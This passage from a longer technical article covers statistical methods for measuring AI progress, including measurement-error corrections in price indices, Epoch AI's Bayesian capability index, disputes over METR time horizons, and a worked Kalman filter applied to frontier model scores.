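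| Treatment of error | Rate, all ten anchors | Median β | Rate without six suspect anchors | Median β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.56 | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.42 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.82 | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 0.43 |
| No correction | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 1.00 | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.48 |

The matched-model indices fell by only 0.07 a year, or about 7%. The six hedonic estimates, from 0.34 to 0.89, correspond to annual price falls of 29% to 59%. Two of their intervals include zero, and Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data.

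Zhu had chosen the plausible-values method in advance, but the draws used only benchmark scores and left out price, the outcome of the regression. Leaving out the outcome flattens the slope, as in the four-model example. With all ten anchors, β was typically only 0.61 times its uncorrected value, so the rate of 0.51 is probably too low.

The result for regression calibration is harder to interpret. With equal classical errors, calibration makes a slope steeper, but here it lowered the median β from 1.00 to 0.82. The standard errors of Zhu's capability estimates range from 0.033 to 3.337, so calibration moves some estimates far more than others and changes how much each model influences the slope. The errors may also not be classical. The result also depends on the mean towards which calibration moves the estimates. Zhu's main version used the average capability of models first priced in the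 same month. Replacing that average with a single mean for all models lowered the rate from 0.75 to 0.63, and replacing it with a linear trend raised the rate to 0.79.

Correcting for error with plausible values also makes the fall in prices appear more sudden. February and September 2025, when the index first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, account for 50% of the total fall with the correction and 38% without it.

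Changing the anchors affected the measured price fall even more than changing the correction did. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years, even after allowing for overall capability. This could mean that the questions were in some models' training data, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing the six anchors left the ranking of the models almost unchanged (correlation 0.998), but it slowed the measured price fall by 0.40 a year with regression calibration and by 0.51 with no correction.

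Both results are possible because a ranking contains no information about distances. Capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as 1, 2 and 10, but a regression on them can give very different slopes. A uniform change of scale would not have affected the price index, because if every distance had doubled, β would have halved and the measured gain in capability would have doubled, leaving their product unchanged. In Zhu's uncorrected analysis, β fell from 1.00 to 0.48, but the average capability gain rose only from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. Removing the anchors had changed the relative distances between models, and none of the three treatments can correct this because they all take the capability scale as given.

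## Estimating one capability level from many benchmarks

Analysts estimate a capability scale from a table of benchmark scores that is mostly empty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ECI, whose first version had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, so about four in five cells were blank. A hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate one latent level per AI model from such a table, with an interval that shows how precisely the available scores determine it.

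### How the index combines scores

In the current ECI, an AI model with capability C has the following expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 ECI points. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points of capability on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

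Benchmarks with steeper curves therefore give more precise estimates of a model's capability. Suppose an AI model scores 59% on WeirdML, which corresponds to 150 ECI points, and 48% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to 145, and that scores on both benchmarks scatter around their curves with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Near the middle, a curve rises by α/4 per ECI point, which is 2 percentage points for WeirdML and 5.25 for ARC-AGI. The scatter therefore corresponds to an error of 5 ECI points on WeirdML and 1.9 on ARC-AGI. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives ARC-AGI 87% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 145.6 with a standard deviation of 1.8.

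A benchmark without a score adds nothing to this calculation. Missing scores cause bias only if their absence depends on the results, for example because developers leave out their weak scores. Epoch runs its own evaluations partly to guard against this.

The example treats difficulty and slope as known. Epoch estimates them together with capability, so doubt about a benchmark widens the intervals of the AI models that took it. Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1, with

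standard deviation = 2σ√(p(1 − p))

Here p is the expected score and σ is the standard deviation of the benchmark's noise at p = 50%. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at p = 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%.

Epoch initially assumes a σ of 0.1 for a typical benchmark, which implies a lot of scatter. A test with N independent questions has the same standard deviation when N = 1/(4σ²), or only 25 questions. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the choice of questions and run-to-run variation would explain about 5% of the variance. The rest would have to come from other sources, including real differences in what each AI model is good at.

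A Bayesian model also needs *priors*, distributions that describe which values are plausible before seeing the data. Capability and difficulty both have wide, flat priors. The priors for slope and noise are hierarchical, so they pull the estimates for poorly measured benchmarks towards typical values. None of these priors depends on release dates.

This beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch replaces those scores with 0.001 and 0.999. The choice of replacement values could matter, since on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 11 points higher than an expected score of 99%. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch includes only AI models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which offers some protection.

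### What the published intervals measure

Ho and colleagues drew error bars by finding how far one capability had to move before the fit became 5% worse. That threshold was arbitrary and did not correspond to a probability. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the current version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The published ECI score is the average of thousands of joint draws, and the 90% interval runs from their 5th to 95th percentile.

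Because Epoch rescales every draw to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, these two anchor models have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. Their errors do not disappear, however. Rescaling transfers them to all the other AI models. For an AI model at level L, let w = (L − 130)/20. Its error on the ECI scale is then approximately

its own error − w × GPT-5's error − (1 − w) × Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error

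The table applies this formula to two AI models at the same level. It assumes that, before rescaling, every AI model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| ECI level | Standard deviation of each score | Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Same, if the analyst ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 1.83 |
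| 162 | 1.98 | 0.74 | 1.41 | 2.80 |
| 174 | 2.70 | 0.86 | 1.41 | 3.82 |

The bottom row is the record level that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Under these assumptions, intervals widen as the frontier moves away from the anchors, even if the evaluations stay equally precise. Two neighbouring AI models share most of this extra error, so subtracting one score from the other cancels most of it. An analyst who knows only the published intervals would overstate the noise in the difference between two such models at a level of 174 by a factor of 2.7.

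### Pulling uncertain estimates towards the group

Because of its flat prior, the ECI does not use one AI model's level to improve the estimate of another's. A hierarchical prior on capability would do this, by pulling each estimate towards the group mean. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. The weight on the AI model's own score is

V / (V + r)

where V is the variance of true levels within the group and r is the noise variance. This is the same ratio as the reliability in regression calibration.

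Suppose the capability scores of a group of AI models released at about the same time have a mean of 150 and a variance of 9. Three of the models score 156, but they differ in the number and quality of their benchmark results.

| Evidence for the score | Noise variance | Weight on own score | Pooled estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many precise results | 1 | 0.90 | 155.4 | 0.9 |
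| Some results | 9 | 0.50 | 153.0 | 2.1 |
| Few or noisy results | 27 | 0.25 | 151.5 | 2.6 |

METR's fixed-slope curve is an extreme case of pooling, because it gives every AI model's success curve the same steepness β. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that pulling the slopes more strongly towards their average kept improving predictions for left-out tasks, until all the slopes were equal. The data evidently contained too little information to estimate a separate slope for each AI model.

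The value that estimates are pulled towards matters too. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly pulled the slopes towards zero, which made every curve too flat. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. Pooling capability towards one overall mean would cause a similar problem in a series that rises over time. If one AI model scores 143 and another scores 157 a year later, pulling both halfway to 150 would reduce the estimated gain from 14 points to 7. The target should instead be the level the trend predicts for each model's release date.

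Even with the right target, pooled estimates are unsuitable for measuring jumps directly. In a group where V and r are both 9, the weight is 0.5, so if two AI models truly differ by 6 points, their pooled estimates will differ by only 3 on average. Their raw scores will differ by 6 on average, but across many pairs, the raw differences will vary more than the true ones.

| Quantity compared | Variance of differences between pairs | Standard deviation |
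|---|---|---|
| True levels | 18 | 4.2 |
| Raw scores | 36 | 6.0 |
| Pooled estimates | 9 | 3.0 |
| Draws from the hierarchical model | 18 | 4.2 |

Like plausible values, the draws have the right spread, so an analyst should calculate the change between two AI models within each draw and then look at the distribution of those changes. But if true capability levels are heavy-tailed, a hierarchical model that assumes a normal distribution will shrink real jumps too much.

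### Passing the uncertainty to a trend model

Epoch AI has made the ECI code public, so an analyst can produce joint draws instead of relying on published intervals. The default run keeps 4,000 of them. The analyst can then pass the information on in three steps:

1. Keep each draw whole, with its levels for all the AI models. Sampling each AI model's level separately would destroy the correlations.
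2. Calculate the average level of each AI model, and the covariance between the levels of every pair.
3. Use the averages as the observed scores, and the whole covariance matrix as the measurement noise in the trend model.

For two AI models a and b, the noise variance of the difference is then

var(a) + var(b) − 2 × cov(a, b)

The standard deviations for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are 1.42 and 0.96 points. The difference between the two would have a standard deviation of 1.71 if their errors were independent, and 1.36 if the errors had a correlation of 0.4, as in the table's top row. The 1.82 points by which o3 exceeded the trend would be 1.1 standard deviations of noise in the first case and 1.3 in the second, which is unremarkable either way.

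The anchors make the covariances particularly important. GPT-5's score of 150 has zero variance in the ECI draws, so a trend model given only variances would treat it as exact. Fitting the trend on Epoch's pre-anchoring scale and converting the results afterwards is safer.

With a flat prior, fitting a trend to each ECI draw as if it were exact would count the noise twice. If errors are independent, the change between neighbouring points in a draw has variance q + 4r. When q and r both equal 1, an analyst who attributed all of this variance to true change would estimate a process variance of 5 instead of 1.

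If the draws are too skewed for a covariance matrix to describe, the analyst can weight each draw by its probability under the trend model. This works because the prior on capability is flat, but with dozens of AI models, nearly all the weight would fall on a few draws.

### Fitting capability and trend in two stages or together

Ho and colleagues first estimated capability without using time, then fitted a line over time to the estimates for frontier models. The line rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A two-stage analysis keeps assumptions about progress out of the capability estimates, which is useful when looking for jumps. Its weakness is that the second stage often treats those estimates as exact.

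A joint model estimates capability and trend together, so uncertainty in one carries over to the other. The trend also makes the capability estimate more precise for an AI model with few results. But a joint model that allows only smooth progress will count part of any real jump as measurement error, so it needs an irregular term, like η, that can be large. A two-stage analysis should give nearly the same answer as a joint model if its first stage uses a flat prior and passes on the full covariance matrix.

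METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model and then regresses the logarithm of that horizon on release date. In the LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss instead used METR's task results to estimate the AI models' ability, the tasks' difficulty and the growth of ability over time in a single statistical model. Each task's difficulty is modeled as a function of the logarithm of its human completion time, plus a random term, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

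Moss tried several growth curves, and the one with a constant doubling time gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). METR's estimate of 131 days is also 4.3 months, so joint fitting did not change the measured speed of progress. Moss warns that the interval is too narrow because the analysis treats human times as exact.

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates capability and difficulty together from AI performance on several benchmarks, without using human times. It then relates difficulty to the human times that are available. Difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time, and the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. This supports exponential growth, but the doubling time lies outside Moss's interval, possibly because the tasks and AI models differ.

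### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss and METR's statisticians disagreed much more about 80% horizons. An invented example shows why the definition matters. Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope β of 1, so it succeeds on 80% of attempts at a one-hour task of average difficulty. Suppose also that half of all one-hour tasks are as hard for AI as a typical ten-hour task, and the other half are as easy as a typical six-minute task. The model would succeed on 29% of attempts at the hard tasks and 98% at the easy ones, or 63% overall. It would reach 80% overall only if the tasks were shortened to about 16 minutes.

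Moss calls the one-hour figure the *typical* horizon and the 16-minute figure the *marginal* horizon. The two horizons are equal at 50% success, because in this model the hard tasks lower the average exactly as much as the easy ones raise it. At 80% success, the two horizons differ greatly in METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% typical horizon of 21 minutes and an 80% marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten.

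A METR researcher replied that METR's method comes closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to all tasks at each length, whether hard or easy for AI, so differences in difficulty already flatten the curve. Moss accepted that METR's figures were not typical horizons but doubted that they were marginal ones either. The researcher's reply is persuasive about the method, but the estimates still differ widely. For a later model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's marginal horizon was about 5 minutes and the typical one was 110.

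Barry, who also does statistical work for METR, had built a separate Bayesian model. It used the marginal definition too, but its 80% horizons for the leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times are only researchers' estimates. Moss used one variance for the random part of difficulty across all tasks, so errors in the estimated times made difficulty look more variable and shortened the marginal horizon. Barry handled the tasks with estimated times separately and defined the horizon using only tasks that people had completed. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who completed them.

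Korenblit, a data science student, later used METR's raw timings to add the missing error in human times. Increasing the assumed standard deviation of the researchers' estimates from 0.8 to 1.25 on the log scale had little effect on the results. But Korenblit did not report new 80% horizons, so these results do not settle the dispute. Moss thinks current 80% estimates depend mostly on prior assumptions. The 50% horizon is better for studying jumps because it is much less sensitive to how a model treats differences between tasks.

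### When one number leaves out real differences

The ECI describes an AI model's capability with one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It works fairly well because AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

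The deviations from this pattern are partly systematic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted combinations of benchmarks that best explain differences in scores. The leading combination, which resembles general capability, accounted for about half the variance. The next, which was only borderline significant, favoured agentic tasks over vision and mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

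High correlations also do not prove that a single ability lies behind the scores. Epoch points out that developers might be improving many separate skills at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested another explanation, that larger AI models tend to be better at everything. Among 4,395 AI models on a public leaderboard, the average correlation between 19 types of task fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for size. This is less of a problem for measuring progress, because an AI model that improves by getting larger has still improved.

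*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 AI models from the same leaderboard. With one general factor, the statistical model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 90% of the time in held-out data. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%, but some questions were still related in ways the factors did not explain. Many leaderboard entries are variants of the same few AI models, so these percentages may not apply to frontier models.

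In a one-dimensional model, these differences in skill are part of the noise, along with luck in the choice of questions and variation between runs. Whether they belong there depends on what the analyst wants to measure. An analyst measuring general capability could just as well have used another equally broad set of benchmarks, so an AI model's special strength on the current set is a source of error. But if the goal is to measure progress in software engineering, a special strength on software engineering benchmarks is part of the signal.

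An AI model that is unusually good at one kind of task tends to score higher on every benchmark of that kind, so the benchmarks' errors as measures of general capability are correlated. Suppose a model has results on eight software benchmarks, each of which estimates its general capability with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If software-specific skill accounts for half the variance of each error, the combined standard deviation is 3.0 points. A one-dimensional statistical model that assumes independence would therefore give an interval less than half as wide as it should be. The effect of software-specific skill may largely cancel when an analyst compares two Claude models, but not when the comparison is between a Claude model and an OpenAI model.

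A jump in one skill can also be hard to see in the general index. If mathematics benchmarks carry a fifth of the weight, a 10-point gain confined to mathematics raises the general estimate by about 2 points. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to check for this. It keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general index but re-estimates capability from the benchmarks in one field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these results for two recent AI models:

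| AI model | General ECI | Field-specific ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 in mathematics, 164 in software engineering |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 in software engineering |

GPT-6 Astra thus leads by 2 points overall and trails by 3 in software engineering. Each field has fewer benchmarks, so part of these gaps may be noise, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in software in most generations of Claude.

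Analysts can also estimate a separate level for each of several skills, with weights that differ by benchmark. In summer 2026, a Bayesian extension of the ECI used four levels: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version, although its data also included groups of human test-takers, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI.

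The table contains too little data to estimate the extra skills without further assumptions. Only 6% of its cells had scores, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of skills until the analysts assumed an ordering of the human groups and expected each new release in a family of AI models to improve on the one before, by more when more time had passed. That expectation pulls the estimates for poorly measured releases towards steady progress, so it could hide some of the jumps that an analyst is looking for.

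## Fitting a Kalman filter to frontier scores

A Kalman filter combines a series of scores with their noise variances to estimate latent capability at each release date. It divides the difference between each score and its predicted value into measurement noise and true change, according to *r*, *q* and the time since the previous release. For the 13 record-setting reasoning models in the ECI, the filter attributes almost all of the apparent burst from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 to noise. But these 13 scores provide little information about how irregular progress is.

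### Predicting and updating the level

The filter keeps an estimate of the level, m, and the variance of that estimate, P. *Modified Bryson-Frazier Smoothing and Hyperparameter Learning for Temporal Gaussian Process Regression* (Colemont, Evens and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for any number of latent quantities. For a single level that drifts by d points a year, the equations reduce to four steps, which the analyst repeats for each release. Here g is the time in years since the previous release, and a minus sign marks a prediction made before using the new score.

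1. Predict the level and its variance: m⁻ = m + dg and P⁻ = P + qg.
2. Calculate the *innovation*, v = y − m⁻, and its variance, S = P⁻ + r.
3. Calculate the *gain*, K = P⁻ / S.
4. Update the estimate: m = m⁻ + Kv and P = (1 − K)P⁻.

The gain is the fraction of the surprise that the filter adds to its capability estimate. A noisier score has a larger r and therefore a smaller gain. A longer gap between scores raises the gain, because capability has had more time to depart from the trend. Unequal gaps need no special treatment, because dg and qg already account for the length of each gap.

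The filter also needs starting values for m and P. *State Space Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, says any reasonable values will do for most real data. But in a series of 13 scores, poor starting values can affect several estimates. A neutral choice is the first score for m and its noise variance for P.

### The update from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3

The calculations below use Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026. Adding later scores would mix two versions of the index. For example, Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162, but the September table gives 161.06.

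The noise standard deviations come from the widths of Epoch's 90% intervals, as before. GPT-5 has no interval, and treating its fixed score as exact would give it a gain of 1, so the filter would set the level to exactly 150 regardless of earlier scores. The calculations instead use the root-mean-square error of the other 12 models, 1.46 points, for GPT-5, and treat all errors as independent.

For the worked example, let q be 4, so that the irregular part of progress has a standard deviation of 2 points over a year. The drift that best fits the scores at this q is 14.0 points a year. After the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filter puts the level at 145.50 with a variance of 0.93. The step to o3, released 16 days or 0.0438 years later, then goes as follows:

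1. The predicted level is 145.50 + 14 × 0.0438 = 146.11, and its variance is 0.93 + 4 × 0.0438 = 1.11.
2. The score of o3 is 147.06, so the innovation is 0.95. Its variance is 1.11 + 0.93 = 2.04, which makes its standard deviation 1.43.
3. The gain is 1.11 / 2.04 = 0.544.
4. The updated level is 146.11 + 0.544 × 0.95 = 146.63, and its variance is 0.456 × 1.11 = 0.51.

The o3 score exceeded Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.82 points more than the trend predicts, but the innovation is only 0.95 because the filter had already attributed part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score to noise. The filter had predicted 146.24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro from the o1-mini and o1 scores. The actual score was 1.61 points lower, and with a gain of 0.46 the filter lowered its estimate by only 0.75.

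An innovation of 0.95 is two thirds of its standard deviation, so about half of all releases should have an innovation at least this large in either direction.

### Looking back with the smoother

The filtered estimate for a release uses only the scores available up to that date. A *smoother* adds the information in later scores by working backwards from the last release. For each earlier release, it calculates

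J = P / P⁻(next)

smoothed level = m + J × (smoothed level of next release − m⁻(next))

The predictions for the next release, marked "next", come from the forward pass. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, J is 0.93 / 1.11 = 0.84. The smoothed level of o3 is 146.25, 0.14 above the prediction of 146.11. The smoothed level of Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore 145.50 + 0.84 × 0.14 = 145.62.

The smoother updates the variance similarly, adding J² times the difference between the next release's smoothed and predicted variances. This difference is never positive, so later data never make an estimate less precise.

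*State Space Models* illustrates the gain in precision with a simulated series of 50 steps in which q and r both equal 1. In a long series with these variances, the theoretical average squared error is 1.62 for the one-step forecast, 1 for the raw observation, 0.62 for the filtered level and 0.45 for the smoothed level. The filtered and smoothed values should therefore be closer to the truth on average than the observations, but the forecasts should not, although the chapter describes all three as closer.

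The table gives the full run for the ECI, with q = 4 and a drift of 14 points a year. The standardised innovation is v divided by the square root of S.

| Model | Score | Noise SD | Predicted level | Standardised innovation | Filtered level | Smoothed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.64 | 1.53 | | | 136.64 | 137.83 |
| o1 | 142.67 | 0.85 | 140.32 | +1.16 | 142.26 | 142.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.42 | 146.24 | −0.83 | 145.50 | 145.62 |
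| o3 | 147.06 | 0.96 | 146.11 | +0.67 | 146.63 | 146.25 |
| o3-pro | 147.51 | 1.62 | 148.74 | −0.63 | 148.37 | 147.92 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 1.46 (assumed) | 150.59 | −0.32 | 150.36 | 149.77 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 1.09 | 152.70 | −1.46 | 151.35 | 151.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 1.15 | 152.96 | +0.07 | 153.00 | 153.46 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 1.28 | 153.89 | +0.75 | 154.29 | 154.53 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.81 | 156.44 | −0.10 | 156.38 | 156.93 |
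| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 1.56 | 157.46 | +0.58 | 157.81 | 158.20 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 1.80 | 159.69 | +0.94 | 160.28 | 160.35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 1.95 | 162.08 | +0.18 | 162.19 | 162.19 |

The smoother estimates that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was 0.99 points too low and o3's was 0.81 points too high. On these estimates, the gain of 2.43 points consists of 0.61 points of drift, 1.79 of noise and 0.02 of irregular progress. The 90% interval for irregular progress runs from −0.63 to +0.67 points. The upper end is equivalent to two and a half weeks of extra progress, compared with about seven weeks if both scores were exact.

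This answer depends partly on q. With a q of 4, irregular progress over 16 days has a standard deviation of 0.42 points, so a jump of 1.82 points would be 4.3 standard deviations. Raising q to 16 increases the estimated irregular part to 0.24 points and widens its interval to about −1.0 to +1.4. The model still attributes most of the excess to noise, but a real jump of more than a point becomes plausible. A heavy-tailed distribution for true change would also make such a jump more plausible.

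The later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly change the result. If we assume that all three versions are equally capable and have independent errors, we can replace the March score with their precision-weighted average, 145.0. This raises the estimated irregular part to 0.06 points.

Exact scores can also make the usual smoother fail, because it divides by P⁻, which is zero after an exact score if q is also zero. This would happen if an analyst treated GPT-5's fixed score as exact and set q = 0. Colemont and colleagues recommend an older algorithm, the modified Bryson-Frazier smoother, which carries scaled innovations backwards and divides only by S. It gives the same smoothed levels wherever the usual smoother works.

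### Estimating drift and process variance

A straight-line fit gives a first indication of how irregular progress could have been. Ordinary least squares through the 13 scores gives a slope of 14.2 points a year, with a residual standard deviation of 1.16 points. The root-mean-square reported error is 1.46 points, so the scores scatter less around the line than their reported errors would predict even if progress were perfectly steady. Steady progress would produce scatter this small about one time in five.

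This comparison gives every score the same weight. However, o1, o3 and GPT-5 Pro have the three smallest reported errors and three of the four largest deviations from the line. Weighting each score by its precision lowers the slope to 13.3 points a year. The sum of the squared deviations, each divided by its noise variance, is then 10.3, close to the 11 that noise alone would produce on average. The scores still show no sign of irregular progress, but they no longer look unusually smooth.

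A likelihood makes it possible to compare values of q directly. If the errors and the irregular parts are normal, the filter's innovations are independent, and the logarithm of the likelihood is

log-likelihood = constant − ½ × sum of (ln S + v²/S)

The analyst runs the filter with many values of q and d and keeps the pair with the highest log-likelihood. A larger q raises S, which makes every surprise less extreme relative to the forecast's uncertainty and so reduces v²/S. It also raises ln S, which lowers the log-likelihood for vaguer forecasts. Without the ln S term, the largest q would always give the highest log-likelihood.

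The next table applies this to the 13 scores, choosing the best drift for each q.

| q | Best drift, with standard error | Sum of ln S | Sum of v²/S | Likelihood relative to q = 0 | Same, averaged over drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 ± 0.8 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.6 ± 1.1 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 0.86 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 13.7 ± 1.4 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 0.77 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 14.0 ± 1.8 | 14.8 | 6.9 | 0.61 | 1.46 |
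| 8 | 14.3 ± 2.4 | 17.2 | 5.6 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 14.6 ± 3.2 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The maximum likelihood estimate of q is exactly zero. The usual 95% limit excludes values whose likelihood is less than about 0.15 times the maximum, so q could still be as high as almost 16. At that upper limit, the irregular part of a year's progress would have a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

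The last column uses *restricted maximum likelihood*, which averages the likelihood over all possible drifts instead of choosing the best one. This likelihood peaks at a q of about 3. The two methods differ because a fitted line follows some of the random wandering that q is supposed to measure. If 13 evenly spaced levels came from a pure random walk, fitting a line to them would remove about 60% of their variation around their average. Ordinary maximum likelihood doesn't account for this, so it tends to underestimate q.

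The restricted estimate of q is not evidence of irregular progress either, because its likelihood is only about 1.5 times that of q = 0. But q affects how precisely we can estimate the pace of progress. The standard error of the drift is 0.8 points a year if q is zero and 1.8 if q is 4. Irregular movements accumulate, so a long run of fast releases can raise the measured slope even if the underlying drift has not changed.

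### Why an estimate of zero is weak evidence

The variance q cannot be negative. When chance makes the scores look smoother than they should, the best-fitting value of q would be below zero, so the estimate is zero instead. Many different samples therefore produce an estimate of zero.

If a series has 13 evenly spaced scores over 635 days, each with a noise variance of 2, and the true q is 4, maximum likelihood would estimate q as zero in roughly four out of five such series. Restricted maximum likelihood would do so in nearly two out of five. Both figures come from a large-sample approximation. An estimate of zero is therefore normal for a series this short, even when progress is moderately irregular.

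The noise variances may also be too large for this purpose, because neighbouring models share errors from common benchmarks and from the two fixed scores. If the errors were independent, the difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 would have a noise standard deviation of 2.7 points. If their correlation is 0.74, as in the earlier example for two models at a level of 162, the standard deviation falls to 1.4. A filter that uses the published variances and ignores the correlation will treat some true change as noise.

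Record selection affects q as well, because the series leaves out genuine setbacks together with unlucky scores.

The analyst can test how much the size of the noise matters by halving and doubling every r. The table gives the results as √q, the standard deviation, in ECI points, of the irregular part of a year's progress. The last column uses a weak prior on √q, a half-normal distribution with a scale of 4 points. This prior has a median of 2.7 points and a 90% interval from 0.3 to 7.8.

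| Noise variance | Maximum likelihood | Restricted maximum likelihood | With weak prior: median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the published value | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 (0.8 to 4.8) |
| As published | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 (0.2 to 4.5) |
| Twice the published value | 0 | 0 | 1.6 (0.1 to 4.5) |

Halving the noise is a realistic case, since Wang found that similar models share roughly half of the error variance in benchmark scores. With the noise halved, both likelihood estimates are clearly above zero. Evidence about the size and correlation of the noise therefore matters more here than the choice between the two likelihoods.

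With the prior, the estimate never falls to exactly zero and is much less sensitive to r. *State Space Models* recommends this Bayesian approach because state-space models often have many parameters for the amount of data. However, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. With the published noise, the scores reduce the upper limit from 7.8 to 4.5 but leave the lower limit almost unchanged. They are evidence against very irregular progress, but they are not enough to distinguish moderately irregular progress from steady progress.

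### When the drift should vary

A constant drift does not suit a series with a known change of pace. Epoch AI puts the earlier trend, for models without reasoning, at 6 points a year. A filter with one drift for both periods would settle between 6 and 14 points a year, so it would keep overestimating the early releases and underestimating the later ones, and it would count the mismatch as process variance.

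One solution is to give each period its own drift. This adds a single parameter, but the analyst has to know when the change happened, and Epoch's analyses differ on the date. An earlier one found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, while the newer one separates the trends by type of model and starts the reasoning trend with o1-mini in September.

Alternatively, the drift can become a second latent quantity:

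level = previous level + g × previous drift + irregular part

drift = previous drift + change in drift

The filter then tracks capability and drift as it would a spacecraft's position and velocity. A surprising score changes both estimates. The analyst must now estimate the variance of the changes in drift as well as q. The reasoning models alone provide only twelve changes, too few to estimate even one of these variances well, so for them it is better to keep the drift constant or put a strong prior on how fast it can change.

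The reasoning series shows a hint of faster growth in later models. Scores rose by 9.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 Pro and by 18.2 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. The difference of 8.7 has a standard error of 4.3 from measurement noise alone, so it looks borderline significant. But GPT-5 Pro falls furthest below the trend line of all 13 models. Splitting the series there makes the first slope as low as possible and the second as high as possible, and noise in GPT-5 Pro's score would distort both.

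### Checking the innovations

If the model is right, its innovations are pure surprise. Three checks follow from this:

- Neighbouring innovations should be uncorrelated. A negative correlation suggests that the gain is too high, so the filter follows noise and then has to correct itself. A positive correlation suggests that the gain is too low or that the drift has changed.
- Standardised innovations should have a variance of 1. A larger value means that q or r is too small, or that extreme changes are more common than the model allows.
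- About 90% of new scores should fall inside the 90% forecast intervals, which extend 1.645√S on either side of each prediction.

The following results are for the 13 scores, using the best drift for each q.

| Check | Expected | q = 0 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of neighbouring innovations | 0 | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| Average squared standardised innovation | about 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Scores inside 90% forecast intervals | 10.8 of 12 | 11 | 12 |

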